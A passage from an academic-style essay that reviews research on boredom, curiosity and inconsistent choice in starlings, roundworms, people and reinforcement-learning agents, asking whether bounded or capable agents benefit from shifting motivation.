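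The birds chose the same option almost every time, so their choices were consistent even though they failed to maximise food. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by comparing the delay to a chase, in which a predator can save time by giving up as soon as it sees its prey getting away. If the starlings could do this, they would spend time only on successful chases, and the informative option would yield one meal for every ten seconds of chasing, however rarely it produced food. The other option would yield one meal for every twenty seconds. The researchers predicted that the preference would vanish if the information came just before the outcome, too late to save any time. Starlings that received it then did not strongly prefer the poorer option.

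However, this calculation leaves out the time a predator spends searching between chases. If it searches for s seconds before each chase, and we ignore eating time, the informative option yields 0.2/(s + 2) meals a second and the other yields 0.5/(s + 10). The informative option is better only if searching takes less than about 3.3 seconds. If it pays off just 10 per cent of the time, the limit falls to 1.25 seconds. Most predators search for longer, so even a starling that could use the information would usually do better with the other option.

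Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that animals ignore search time when they compare foods side by side because their ways of deciding evolved for meeting one prey at a time. Their evidence is that they could predict the starlings' choices from how quickly the birds responded to each option when it appeared alone. If they are right, the preference is a side effect of a rule that works well enough in the wild. Vasconcelos, Machado and Pandeirada (2018) argue more generally that selection can optimise without producing optimal behaviour, because animals work under constraints.

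### Worms and crossed signals

Some of the clearest evidence of side effects comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019), in *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, put 200 to 400 worms on a plate with spots of attractive odours and counted how many went to each. They were testing whether a third odour would change the worms' preference between the other two.

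In most cases the third odour did not change the worms' preference between the other two. The exceptions came when it stimulated a neuron that the worms used to smell their favourite odour but not their second favourite. Their preference for the favourite then weakened, and in some experiments they came to prefer the second favourite. Mutant worms with two copies of that neuron reversed their preference at lower concentrations of the third odour.

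One possible redescription is that the favourite and third odours occur together in nature only around something harmful, so worms would be right to avoid the combination. Cohen and colleagues tested this by putting both odours in one spot. Contrary to the prediction, the mixture attracted worms more than the favourite alone, and about as much as the two attractions added together. They concluded that the inconsistency was a "bug" rather than a "feature".

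They explain the bug with a model of *value normalisation*, in which the nervous system divides the signal for each option by a total that includes the signals for other options. This keeps the signals within the range that neurons can transmit. In the simplest version, the normalised signal for option A is

A/(k + A + B + C)

where each letter stands for the strength of an option's raw signal and k is a constant. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, B is 8 and k is 2. Without C, the normalised signals are 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B. If C is 5, they fall to 0.40 and 0.32. A is still ahead, but by less, so random noise in the neurons will more often cause the animal to choose B. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) describe this effect in general terms: a larger divisor makes values smaller relative to the error, and mistakes become more likely.

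Dividing both signals by the same total can't reverse their order. But C can reverse it if it adds only to A's divisor, as when C interferes with a neuron that senses A and not B. A C of 5 then lowers A's signal to 0.40, equal to B's, and a C of 10 lowers it to 0.33, which makes B's signal the stronger one.

In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues looked for circular preferences as well as reversals. They tested all 378 pairs of 28 options, which were seven chemicals at various strengths and a blank. Worms reliably preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A moderate background of diacetyl made trimethylthiazole repellent, whereas a background of trimethylthiazole left diacetyl as attractive as before. Neural recordings suggested that this asymmetry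 began in the cells that sense the odours.

A group can choose in a circle even when each member has a consistent ranking, as with Ruth's three rankings of food. Iwanir and colleagues therefore retested the minority of worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. These worms chose diacetyl the second time, which suggests that they did not have a different ranking from the rest.

### Inconsistency that reduces errors

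Interference between odours does not seem to benefit the worm, though Cohen and colleagues suggest it may be a drawback of having an efficient nervous system. In people, a way of deciding that produces circular choices can improve accuracy. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (2016), Tsetsos and colleagues studied people who compared streams of values and judged which stream was higher on average. They found evidence of *selective integration*, in which people give less weight to whichever value is lower at each moment.

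A constructed example shows how this leads to intransitive choice. Stream X has the values 1, 2, 3, stream Y has 3, 1, 2 and stream Z has 2, 3, 1, so each adds up to 6. The streams are compared in pairs, and the lower value at each moment is halved. X beats Y, because X scores ½ + 2 + 3 = 5½ and Y scores 3 + ½ + 1 = 4½. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same scores. In one experiment, Tsetsos and colleagues showed people streams that beat each other in a circle like this, and the participants' choices violated transitivity.

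Selective integration helps because it protects the choice from noise that enters after a person has added up the values. If one stream is 6, 6, 6 and the other is 5, 5, 5, the true totals differ by 3, but halving the lower values widens the gap to 10½. Late noise is then much less likely to hide the difference. People with more late noise also relied more on selective integration, as we would expect if it compensates for the noise.

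But selective integration also throws information away. If one stream is 6, 6, 2 and the other is 5, 5, 6, the second has the higher total, by 16 to 14. Halving the lower number in each pair makes the first win by 13 to 11. Without late noise, an agent would have no reason to risk this error. The method is therefore best only for some bounded agents, and an agent that could add accurately should stop using it.

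Some effects of decoys on people may have a similar explanation. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, argue that a person who can't judge value precisely may learn about two options by comparing them with a third. For example, a decoy that is plainly worse than one option is some evidence that this option is good. Someone who already knew exactly what both options were worth would learn nothing from the decoy and should ignore it.

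### Would a more capable agent still choose this way?

A more capable forager in McNamara and colleagues' model would still choose food A over B, B over C and C over A, because that pattern gains the most energy. It might even do so more reliably, having learned more about what each set of options implies for the future. By contrast, the worms' reversals depend on shared neurons, and selective integration depends on late noise. An agent without those limits could choose consistently and do at least as well.

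The argument that capable agents need inconsistent goals has a problem, because the violations of consistent choice that would survive greater ability serve a single goal. They disappear when the options are described by what they lead to. The violations that are harder to remove by redescribing the options come from limits on the agent, so an agent with different limits may not need them. A defender of the argument could reply that every physical agent has some limits. That seems right, but the defender would still have to show that a particular system's limits make consistency too demanding.

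Full violations of transitivity also seem to be uncommon. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes them as relatively scarce, and *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* reports none when mice chose between different volumes or probabilities of reward. Of the 243 sets of three different chemicals that Iwanir and colleagues could confidently classify, only 3 per cent formed a full circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees and slime moulds. In one case, male fruit flies' preferences among females from ten inbred strains formed a single ranking from first to tenth.

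These results count against the idea that animals benefit from inconsistency in general. They are weaker evidence against the circular choices that McNamara and colleagues predict, because the options in most laboratory tests do not signal what will be available next. A good test would train animals where the options do signal this, then remove the signal and see whether the circular choices disappear.

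## Boredom as a signal of opportunity cost

The marginal value theorem gives the moment when a forager should leave a patch, but the animal also needs a mechanism that makes it leave. In people, boredom may be part of that mechanism. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues proposed in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (2013) that the unpleasant feelings people have during a task reflect the value of what they could be doing instead. The rival idea was that mental work uses up some physical resource, and that performance falls as the resource runs out.

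### Comparing a task with its alternatives

Kurzban and colleagues start from a limit on what people can do at once. Ruth, the office worker with the dull quarterly report, can walk and talk at the same time, but she can't add up figures while drafting a contract, because both tasks need the same few mental mechanisms. Using them for one task therefore has an opportunity cost. Kurzban and colleagues suggest that the mind estimates this opportunity cost and that people experience the estimate as effort or boredom, which inclines them to do something else.

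In their commentary *Maximising utility does not promote survival*, Cohen and Saling asked why the opportunity cost of a task should rise the longer someone does it. Tasks get harder to bear with repetition, but the account so far does not explain why the alternatives should keep looking better.

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, offer an answer. In their model, the worth of an activity has two parts:

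Q_VOI = Q + VOI

Q is the reward the agent expects on present knowledge, and VOI, the value of information, is what the agent would gain later from what it learns. The second part is itself a product:

VOI = Gain × Need

Gain is the average improvement in a later choice, and Need is the number of later choices that would benefit, with more distant ones counting for less.

Their example has two tasks. One always gives a reward of 1 per round. The other gave 0 when the agent last observed it, and its reward rises or falls by 1 each round with equal probability. Its expected reward therefore stays at 0, and an agent that cared only about the next round would never try it. But the longer the agent stays away, the further the reward may have moved from 0. If it has risen above 1, the agent can stay, and if it has fallen, the agent loses only one round before going back. With a discount factor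 of 0.75, Need is 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 3.

| Rounds since the last look | Chance that the other task pays more than 1 | Gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.44 | **1.31** |
| 6 | 34% | 0.59 | 1.78 |

After two rounds, for instance, the other task has a one in four chance of yielding 2, which is 1 more than the steady task, so Gain is 0.25. The steady task is always worth 1, because the agent has nothing left to learn from it. The agent should therefore check the other task after four rounds. If it expects more rounds, so that Need is 5, it should check after two. This fits an earlier finding that people explore more in longer games, which Agrawal and colleagues reproduce with their model.

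The opportunity cost of a task can rise because the person is losing track of everything else, and often also because the task has less left to teach. The first effect depends on a changing world. If the other task's payment never changed, the person would need to check it only once. The model thus supports premise 1, that bounded agents in changing environments do better when their motivation shifts, even though its agent's reward stays the same throughout.

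Working out the value of information exactly is impossible for most real tasks. Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein, in *The Motivational Processes of Sense-Making*, argue that feelings such as boredom stand in for calculations that would take too much effort. Chater, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2019), in *Boredom and Flow*, model how this could work. A person has two estimates of what else is available: a deliberate one, E, which takes attention, and a quick one, I, which rests on cues such as a phone lying on the desk. If the quick estimate deserves a weight of w, the person should leave an activity worth U when U is less than wI + (1 − w)E. But deliberation makes the final decision, and it compares U only with E. The quick system can correct the decision by making the activity feel better or worse by the amount

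h = (U − I) × w/(1 − w)

Suppose the report is worth 5 to Ruth, her deliberate estimate of the alternatives is 4, and the phone raises her quick estimate to 8. If the two estimates are weighted equally, the alternatives are worth 6, so she should leave. Deliberation alone would keep her at her desk, since 5 is more than 4. But h is −3, so the report feels worth only 2, and she leaves. Without the phone, the quick estimate might be 3, which would make h +2 and leave her absorbed in her work, a state psychologists call flow.

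### Other explanations of boredom

In *On the Function of Boredom*, Bench and Lench (2013) also think boredom pushes people to do something else, but they say it arises as an emotion fades. Newlyweds, for example, are blissful on honeymoon, but as the feeling weakens, lounging about begins to bore them and they go back to work. On this view, boredom makes people want any change, even one for the worse. Drivers bored in traffic may stare at a gruesome accident because it is something different.

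A third group of theories explains boredom by failures of attention or meaning. Westgate and Wilson (2018), in *Boring thoughts and bored minds*, argue that people are bored when a task demands too much or too little of their minds, or when it serves no goal they value. Elpidorou, in *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement*, defines boredom by its role of registering that a person's mind is not satisfactorily engaged and helping to restore engagement.

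These theories agree about most everyday cases. Westgate and Wilson found that a task became less boring when doing it well earned money for charity. This fits both their account and the opportunity-cost account, because the donations made the task more meaningful and also more valuable relative to the alternatives. The theories disagree when only the alternatives change. If a guard watching a gauge learns for certain that nothing else available is better, the opportunity-cost account implies that the boredom should fade. On Bench and Lench's account it should continue, since the guard's emotional response to the task has still worn off, and on Westgate and Wilson's it should continue as long as the job is too easy or pointless. If someone then puts a good novel on the guard's desk, the opportunity-cost account implies more boredom. The other two give no direct reason to expect this, although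 the novel might make it harder to concentrate.

Charney, in *Can tasks be inherently boring?*, objects that the opportunity-cost account reverses cause and effect. Given the same pay, anyone would rather spend three hours piloting a simulated spacecraft than watching the second hand of a clock, because clock-watching is dull in itself. Someone who hates chess thinks longingly of other things *because* chess is boring. This is a good objection to any version in which only the alternatives matter. It has less force against Agrawal and colleagues' model, which also counts a task's own reward and what can be learned from it, so a task that offers little of either compares badly with almost anything. Whether the alternatives make any difference of their own remains in dispute.

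### Better alternatives and the same dull task

Struk, Scholer and colleagues (2020), in *Rich environments, dull experiences*, tested this by asking 228 students to entertain themselves for 15 minutes with only their thoughts. Some sat in a bare room, and others sat in a room with an open laptop, a half-finished jigsaw, a partly built Lego car, paper and crayons, which they were told not to touch. A hidden camera recorded who obeyed. Among the 182 who did, boredom averaged 4.47 on a nine-point scale in the well-stocked room and 3.62 in the bare one. The difference is modest, but Struk and colleagues had registered this surprising prediction in advance.

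However, a jigsaw can distract people as well as tempt them. Agrawal and colleagues describe an older experiment in which irrelevant noise made a comprehension task more boring, even though the noise gave people nothing better to do. Also, if the students in the well-stocked room were bored because they wanted to use what they saw, we would expect them to report a stronger wish to do something, but they did not report a significantly stronger one.

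An experiment by Geana and colleagues (2016), which Agrawal and colleagues also describe, kept temptations out of view. Participants chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, knowing what task would come afterwards. Those expecting a more interesting task found the first one more boring, and people who reported more boredom also explored more. Yet participants could not reach the next task any sooner, so an agent that calculated correctly would have ignored its value. The result fits Chater and colleagues' description of a quick estimate that responds to cues and is often wrong.

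*Inattention over time-on-task* (Drody, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from Tam and Inzlicht. People who had to watch a single video after being free to switch between videos found it more boring than people who watched the single video first. But they had also been watching videos for longer by then, which could also have made them more bored.

### Exploring, choosing and trying

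In another of Geana and colleagues' experiments, people guessed the next number between 0 and 100. In one version, the numbers clustered around an average that people could learn. In a second, every number was equally likely, and in a third, the researchers revealed each number beforehand. People who could move freely between versions spent the most time on the first, although the third paid best. A separate group reported more boredom when their errors were changing less, which suggests that they were learning less.

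This is good evidence that people give up reward for information, but weaker evidence that doing so benefits them, because the average of some made-up numbers is useless outside the experiment. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* reports a related preference. People came to avoid whichever of two options brought more monotonous stimulation, and those who avoided it more also tended to report more boredom.

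Boredom can also make people choose harder work. Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, gave students 60 choices between pairs of tasks. One task was to add 1 to each of four digits shown in quick succession. Another was to add 3 to each digit (so 3, 7, 1, 9 became 6, 0, 4, 2), and the third was to do nothing for ten seconds. No choice shortened the experiment or earned anything extra. The analysis covered 49 students who took part online and 51 who handed over their phones and sat alone in a laboratory room.

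Both groups were more likely to choose adding 3 when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was adding 1. The odds of choosing the harder option were 2.55 times as high in the laboratory as online, so a student who would choose it half the time online would choose it about 72 per cent of the time in the laboratory. Online students preferred doing nothing to adding 3, while laboratory students preferred adding 3. This makes sense if students at home who chose to do nothing could do something else instead. But students knew which version they were signing up for, so the laboratory may have attracted those who liked effort. An experimenter was also around for part of the laboratory session, which may have affected their choices.

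Embrey and colleagues warn against counting this as a success for Kurzban and colleagues, because any theory of choice is consistent with people's choices depending on the options available. The account's more distinctive prediction is that people will try less hard at a task when the alternatives are better, but accuracy did not depend on the alternative. The ratings gave the account mixed support. In the laboratory, adding 1 seemed less boring when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was adding 3, as the account implies. But students also rated both sums as more demanding when the alternative was doing nothing. If felt effort reflects the value of the next-best activity, the sums should have felt easier when students liked the alternative less.

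Another possibility is that ten-second tasks are too short for effort to slip. Drody and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with a longer task, in which 166 students watched a stream of letters for about 20 minutes and pressed a key whenever a letter repeated. The students could also turn on an unrelated video at any time. The experimenters told about half of them that they could leave the hour-long session early, with full credit, if they did well, and that watching the video would not count against them.

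The median student with ordinary instructions had the video on for about 212 of the 468 trials, compared with 15 for the median student with the incentive. The incentive also slowed the rise in viewing and the fall in performance over the session. In a second study, motivation fell in both groups, but more slowly with the incentive.

These results are hard to explain by a resource running out, because an exhausted person should not want to take on a second activity. They fit the opportunity-cost account well. The incentive was time to do something else, so for the students who were offered it, concentrating on the letters was the best way to get to the alternatives. But the results don't rule out Westgate and Wilson's account, since the incentive also gave students a reason to do an otherwise pointless task.

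### When boredom leads nowhere

People who are bored most often generally do badly, though they should do well if boredom moves people on to better things. Bench and Lench list links between *boredom proneness*, the tendency to be bored often, and gambling, drug and alcohol abuse, binge eating and dropping out of school.

People prone to boredom also seem to have trouble getting started. Mugon, Struk and Danckert (2018), in *A Failure to Launch*, surveyed 12,950 students over seven terms. In every term, students more prone to boredom tended to describe themselves less as people who just get on with things (correlations from −0.30 to −0.39) and more as people who evaluate and compare (0.08 to 0.22). Mugon and colleagues suggest that boredom-prone people may be unable to tell which activities are worth more, unwilling to make the effort, or inclined to choose the "right" activity over one that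 would hold their interest.

Boredom can be useful as a momentary feeling even when a lasting tendency toward it is harmful. Westgate (2019) compares boredom to pain, whose usefulness depends on how people respond to it. Someone in constant pain is not especially well protected from injury. Chater and colleagues' model allows for a similar failure in boredom. If a person's quick estimate of what the alternatives are worth is stuck at 8 while every available activity is worth 5, each activity feels worth 2 as soon as it starts, so the person will be bored by everything and switching won't help.

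Bieleke, Wolff and Keller (2022), in *Getting trapped in a dead end?*, asked 323 online workers how often they are bored, how strongly they feel they must avoid or escape boredom, and how they usually react when they have to stop pursuing a goal. People who were bored more often were worse at taking up new goals (a correlation of −0.32), while people with a stronger urge to escape boredom were slightly better at it (0.12). The results were similar among 97 students whose plans the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted.

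The opposite signs support the distinction between being bored often and acting on boredom. But a correlation of 0.12 accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation between people, which is a small benefit if boredom exists to prompt action. Neither measure was related to how readily the online workers let go of old goals, although Bench and Lench's account suggests that an urge to escape boredom should help with this too. The questions were about goals that had become unattainable, where boredom may matter less than disappointment. All these findings about boredom proneness are correlations, so people may be bored often because they fail to start things.

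The poor outcomes of boredom-prone people therefore show that frequent boredom is no advantage in itself, but not that boredom is a defect. To benefit from being bored, people also need a fair idea of what the alternatives are worth and the self-control to take one up. In Bieleke and colleagues' sample, self-control and boredom proneness correlated at −0.62.

### New goals or a new way to serve old ones?

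Bench and Lench write that boredom leads people to pursue new goals, but most of the goals involved are instrumental. Their claim therefore gives only weak support to premise 2, that shifting motivation is inconsistency in goals. The newlyweds who go back to work presumably wanted careers before the wedding, and the students who turned on a video had never cared about repeated letters for their own sake. Agrawal and colleagues' agent repeatedly changes tasks to maximize its long-run reward. In their model, boredom shifts effort between activities without changing the terminal goal.

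If Bench and Lench are right about the mechanism, boredom also involves a state-dependent preference. Their honeymooners can get bored without learning anything new about work or beaches, because the same beach gives them less pleasure than it did. Agrawal and colleagues' agent moves because its knowledge of the alternatives is out of date. The gauge-watching guard could help to separate the two mechanisms, since reliable news about the alternatives should relieve boredom caused by outdated knowledge but not boredom caused by fading pleasure. Neither mechanism requires a new terminal goal.

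Embrey and colleagues cite experiments in which bored people gave themselves electric shocks or looked at disgusting pictures. It is hard to see what other goal a shock would serve, so these people seem to have wanted relief from boredom for its own sake. If so, avoiding boredom is one more terminal goal, which people always have and which gets stronger as a dull task goes on. It can conflict with their other goals, as when a student who wants to pass an exam can't bear another hour of revision. That would be internal conflict, because relief and passing the exam are different rewards. A disagreement between Chater and colleagues' two estimates would not be internal conflict if both were estimates of the same thing.

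Boredom might still change terminal goals indirectly. Someone who takes up the cello out of boredom may come to value playing for its own sake. The studies here show that boredom affects which task people choose and, in the longer sessions, how much attention they give it. They couldn't detect a change in terminal goals, because they recorded what people did and felt during a single session or asked them once about their habits.

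## Curiosity and self-chosen goals in reinforcement learning

None of the foraging experiments compared animals that could get bored with animals that could not. Researchers can make this comparison with artificial agents because they write the agent's reward and can add or remove a term for boredom or curiosity. Such a term is an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent itself generates, for example when it encounters something new or gets better at predicting its surroundings. Researchers usually add one because an agent rewarded only for a rare outcome may never learn how to bring it about.

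### Rewards too rare to find

Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor 100 steps long and gets a reward only at the other end. It doesn't yet know which direction is better, so it steps left or right at random. It needs about 10,000 steps on average to get there, because it keeps undoing its progress. If every step to the left sends it back to the start, it has to step right 100 times in a row, which takes more than 10³⁰ steps on average.

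Until the agent reaches the end, all its rewards are zero, so it has no basis for preferring one action over another or for changing its policy. *When Should Agents Explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that an agent can't learn about something it has never encountered. An intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from on the way. If it also gets a small reward for each new square it visits, and can plan a route to the nearest unvisited square, it will reach the end of either corridor in about 100 steps.

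### Surprise and learning progress

Surprise is an obvious candidate for an intrinsic reward. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes an earlier design with two parts, a world model that predicts what will happen next and a controller that chooses actions. The controller got a reward whenever the world model made a mistake, so it sought out situations that the model could not yet predict. As the model learned from those situations, its mistakes became smaller and the reward faded. Schmidhuber says the controller gets "bored" and turns to something else, but this boredom was just the loss of reward and needed no separate mechanism.

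This works badly when some things are unpredictable however long the agent studies them. Say the agent can listen to a melody or watch someone toss a fair coin. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for the coin is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. The error for the melody halves with each visit.

| Visit | Melody: error | Melody: fall in error | Coin: error | Coin: fall in error |
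|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |

If an agent is rewarded for its prediction errors, it listens to the melody once and then watches the coin forever. Schmidhuber instead rewarded *learning progress*, the fall in error. The agent then stays with the melody until it has little left to learn, and it never turns to the coin.

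Schmidhuber tested a reward for learning progress in a small world with 100 states, which responded to the agent partly at random and partly in a fixed way. The agent's errors in predicting the fixed responses fell up to ten times faster with this reward than when it explored at random. The curious agent found the states where its model could still improve and concentrated on them.

Dropping the melody is activity switching, as when a forager leaves a depleted patch, because the agent wants better predictions throughout.

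### Testing boredom as a separate mechanism

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018) gave boredom its own mechanism in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*. They compare their agent to a child throwing a ball for a dog. The child can predict where a given throw will land. The dog has to predict this without knowing which throw is coming, so it can only learn the child's usual throws. The gap between the two predictions shows how much the choice of throw still matters. As the dog learns, the gap shrinks and the usual throws become boring. The child is rewarded by how much the gap shrinks, so it has to invent new throws to keep earning rewards.

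Yu and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated landscape with a valley that pulled it in and hills that pushed it away. Each agent gathered experience for 30,000 steps, then trained its world model on it for another 30,000 steps. They ran each type of agent 128 times and measured the final model's average error as a percentage of the largest distance between test states.

| Agent | Final error |
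|---|---|
| Boredom mechanism | **1.24%** |
| Learning progress | 1.29% |
| Rewards sampled from those of the boredom agents | 1.30% |
| Rewards drawn at random | 1.63% |
| Random actions | 22.1% |

A model that the researchers trained on evenly spaced examples from the whole landscape had an error of 0.84 per cent.

The boredom agents outperformed the other curious agents by a statistically reliable margin, but only by 0.05 percentage points. The other agents' reward for learning progress also fades as they learn, so the experiment compared two forms of boredom. It is weaker evidence about whether an agent needs boredom at all, because even agents given meaningless random rewards achieved most of the improvement over random action. Agents acting at random got stuck in the valley, and random rewards presumably helped by making an agent favour some actions for long enough to get out. The simulator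 also had no randomness, so the experiment could not test whether the boredom mechanism avoids the coin-watching problem.

### When the best reward is not the designer's

In those experiments a good world model was the whole aim. Designers usually want something else, and curiosity is useful to them only if it helps the agent do that. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward a designer should give an agent to get what the designer wants. They define the optimal reward as

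r* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of the agent's life when it learns from the reward r, F(h) is how well that history scores on the designer's objective, and E is the average over the environments the agent might face. The designer's own objective is one of the possible rewards, so the optimal reward can do no worse than that objective, and the question is whether it can do better.

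In one experiment it did so by a factor of several hundred. The agent spent 10,000 steps on a three-by-three grid divided into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could see the worm only when they were on the same square. At every step it calculated the best plan under its model of the world, but the model did not record which corridors the agent had just checked.

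The designer wanted the agent to eat as many worms as possible. An agent rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5 on average. The first agent did worse because its model wrongly predicted food where it had found some before, and it got stuck.

Singh and colleagues then searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a reward for novelty. The novelty reward for an action was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. Repeating an action there after one step earns 0, and repeating it after 100 steps earns 0.99. The best mix gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. An agent with this mix ate 408.7 worms, although the designer didn't care about novelty.

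Intrinsic rewards can also lead an agent to learn skills before it needs them. In another of their experiments, food appeared in two boxes only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward penalized the agent less for opening a box than for leaving it shut, so the agent played with the boxes while they were empty. By the time food arrived, it had learned how to reach and open them.

Singh and colleagues think natural selection did something similar to animals. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food, and exploring remains rewarding even when it no longer leads to food. If Singh and colleagues are right, animals value exploring for its own sake, and curiosity is one of their terminal goals.

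The same goes for the worm-eating agent. We can't usually infer a trained agent's goal from its reward, but this agent explicitly plans to maximise its reward, so it does pursue novelty for its own sake. Its goal differs from the designer's without being inconsistent. The weights on eating and novelty never change, and the agent adds the two into a single total, unlike an agent with separate drives that can conflict. Its preference between particular places does change, depending on where it has been lately.

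#### What happens when the limits are lifted

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that intrinsic rewards help because they make up for an agent's limitations. They ran the worm experiment for longer and added an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked. This agent ate 115.3 worms per thousand steps, compared with 74.5 for the forgetful agent with the novelty reward, so the novelty reward only partly made up for the lack of memory.

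They then let the agent see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that could not plan at all moved at random regardless of its reward. An agent that could plan at least eight steps ahead could always find a route to the worm, so rewarding only eating was optimal. Rewarding novelty helped agents between these two limits, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning would have. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward that differed from its designer's objective.

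These results support premise 1, that bounded agents do better when their motivation shifts with context, at least if wanting whatever one has not done lately counts as shifting motivation. They make it harder to defend premise 4, the step from animals and small agents to capable AI, because the benefit disappeared as the agent became more capable. A reward that helps a limited agent could even hinder the agent once it becomes more capable. If the forgetful agent gained a good memory but kept its large weight on novelty, it would probably keep wandering when it could go straight to the worm. Real agents always have some limits, though, and how far planning can replace curiosity in them is a separate question.

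The right intrinsic reward also depends on which limitation the agent has. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the shortest way to the worm led through a dark room where the agent could not tell two squares apart. When rewarded only for eating, the agent kept going in and coming out on the same side, and ate 13.8 worms per thousand steps. With the best reward, which penalised it for going where its model made errors, it took the long way round and ate 89.5 worms, close to the best possible 90.3. Schmidhuber's early controller, which was rewarded for mistakes, would have been drawn to the dark room, so an agent should seek out its own errors only where it can learn from them.

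### Taking turns at exploring

Singh and colleagues' agent weighed food against novelty at every step. People often separate exploration from their other goals, for example by setting aside an afternoon to learn to ride a bicycle. Many learning agents instead explore by taking an occasional random action. This is like living normally but turning a pedal once every few minutes, which Pîslar and colleagues point out would be an odd way to learn to ride.

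Pîslar and colleagues tested longer periods of exploration on seven Atari video games. Their agents switched during a game between an exploit mode, in which they pursued the score, and an explore mode, in which they either acted at random or pursued only novelty. Across the seven games combined, these agents did better than both agents that explored one step at a time and agents that stayed in one mode for a whole game.

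Some agents switched on a timer, and others when their predictions went wrong. The second kind compared an earlier estimate of value with what had happened since:

D = |earlier estimate − (rewards since then + present estimate)|

with later amounts discounted in the usual way. Suppose an agent expected 10 points, has since scored 3 and now expects 4 more. Ignoring discounting, D is 3, and a large enough D makes it explore. This signal had a clear advantage over the timer in the game *Frostbite*, but not across the games in general. Starting a game in explore mode also helped in some games and hurt in others, so when to explore seems to depend heavily on the task.

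When an agent ignores the score for a while and pursues only novelty, its exploration still serves the score, although its goal appears to have changed. In the more adaptive versions, a separate controller adjusted how often and how long the agent explored to maximise the score. Pîslar and colleagues also measured performance with exploration turned off. Switching helped the agents learn to play well, but they did not need it to play well afterwards.

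Yu, Mguni and colleagues (2022), in *SEREN*, designed an agent that automatically explores less as its uncertainty falls. One part of the agent pursues the reward, and another can take control to reduce uncertainty but incurs a fixed penalty each time. Once little uncertainty remains, reducing it further no longer justifies the penalty, so the agent only exploits. If the environment kept changing, uncertainty would return and the agent would explore again.

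### Goals chosen for expected surprise

In all these designs, researchers decided in advance what the agent would be rewarded for. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an agent that chooses its own goal, gets a reward for reaching it, and then chooses another. It chooses each goal using a *subjective function*, a higher-order objective that depends on the agent's state.

The agent could simply choose the goal with the highest value, but then it would pick the nearest achievable goal again and again. Gershman wants it to lose interest in a goal once it has mastered it, as people rarely want to keep retracing a maze they have solved. The proposal is to choose goals by *expected prediction error*. The prediction error at each step is

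δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where r is the reward, V̂ is the agent's estimate of value, s is the present state and s′ is the next one. The error is positive when things turn out better than the agent estimated. The pull of a goal, U, is the discounted sum of the errors the agent can expect while pursuing it. Written out, with numbers for the successive steps, the sum begins

(r₀ + γV̂₁ − V̂₀) + γ(r₁ + γV̂₂ − V̂₁) + …

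The γV̂₁ in the first bracket cancels the −γV̂₁ from the second, and the same happens to every later estimate. This leaves the discounted rewards, which add up to the goal's true value V, minus the first estimate:

U = V − V̂

The cancellation works only if the agent's estimates stay fixed, or change very slowly, during the calculation.

If a goal is worth 10 and the agent estimates its value at 4, the goal's pull on the agent is 6, the difference between the two. The pull falls to zero once the estimate reaches 10.

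| Piece | Worth (V) | Estimate (V̂) | Pull (V − V̂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz | 10 | 4 | **6** |
| Short study | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Old favourite | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Sonata | 8 | 12 | −4 |

She begins with the waltz. Once her estimate of the waltz passes 5, the study has the stronger pull, so she switches to it. She avoids the sonata because it would disappoint her, and she never plays her old favourite, although it is worth the most.

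Never playing the best piece seems undesirable, so Gershman also describes a mixture of value and surprise, αV + (1 − α)U, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2, the waltz starts with a pull of 6.8, the study with 5.2 and the old favourite with 4. The pianist practises the first two until both have a pull below 4, then returns to her old favourite permanently. A small α thus produces an agent that explores first and later settles on one option.

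This agent would avoid the coin-watching problem. If a gamble pays 0 or 20 with equal chances and the agent correctly values it at 10, the good and bad surprises cancel out and the gamble doesn't attract it. The agent also can't easily make itself happy by deciding that everything is wonderful, because its estimates would rise to match and nothing would attract it.

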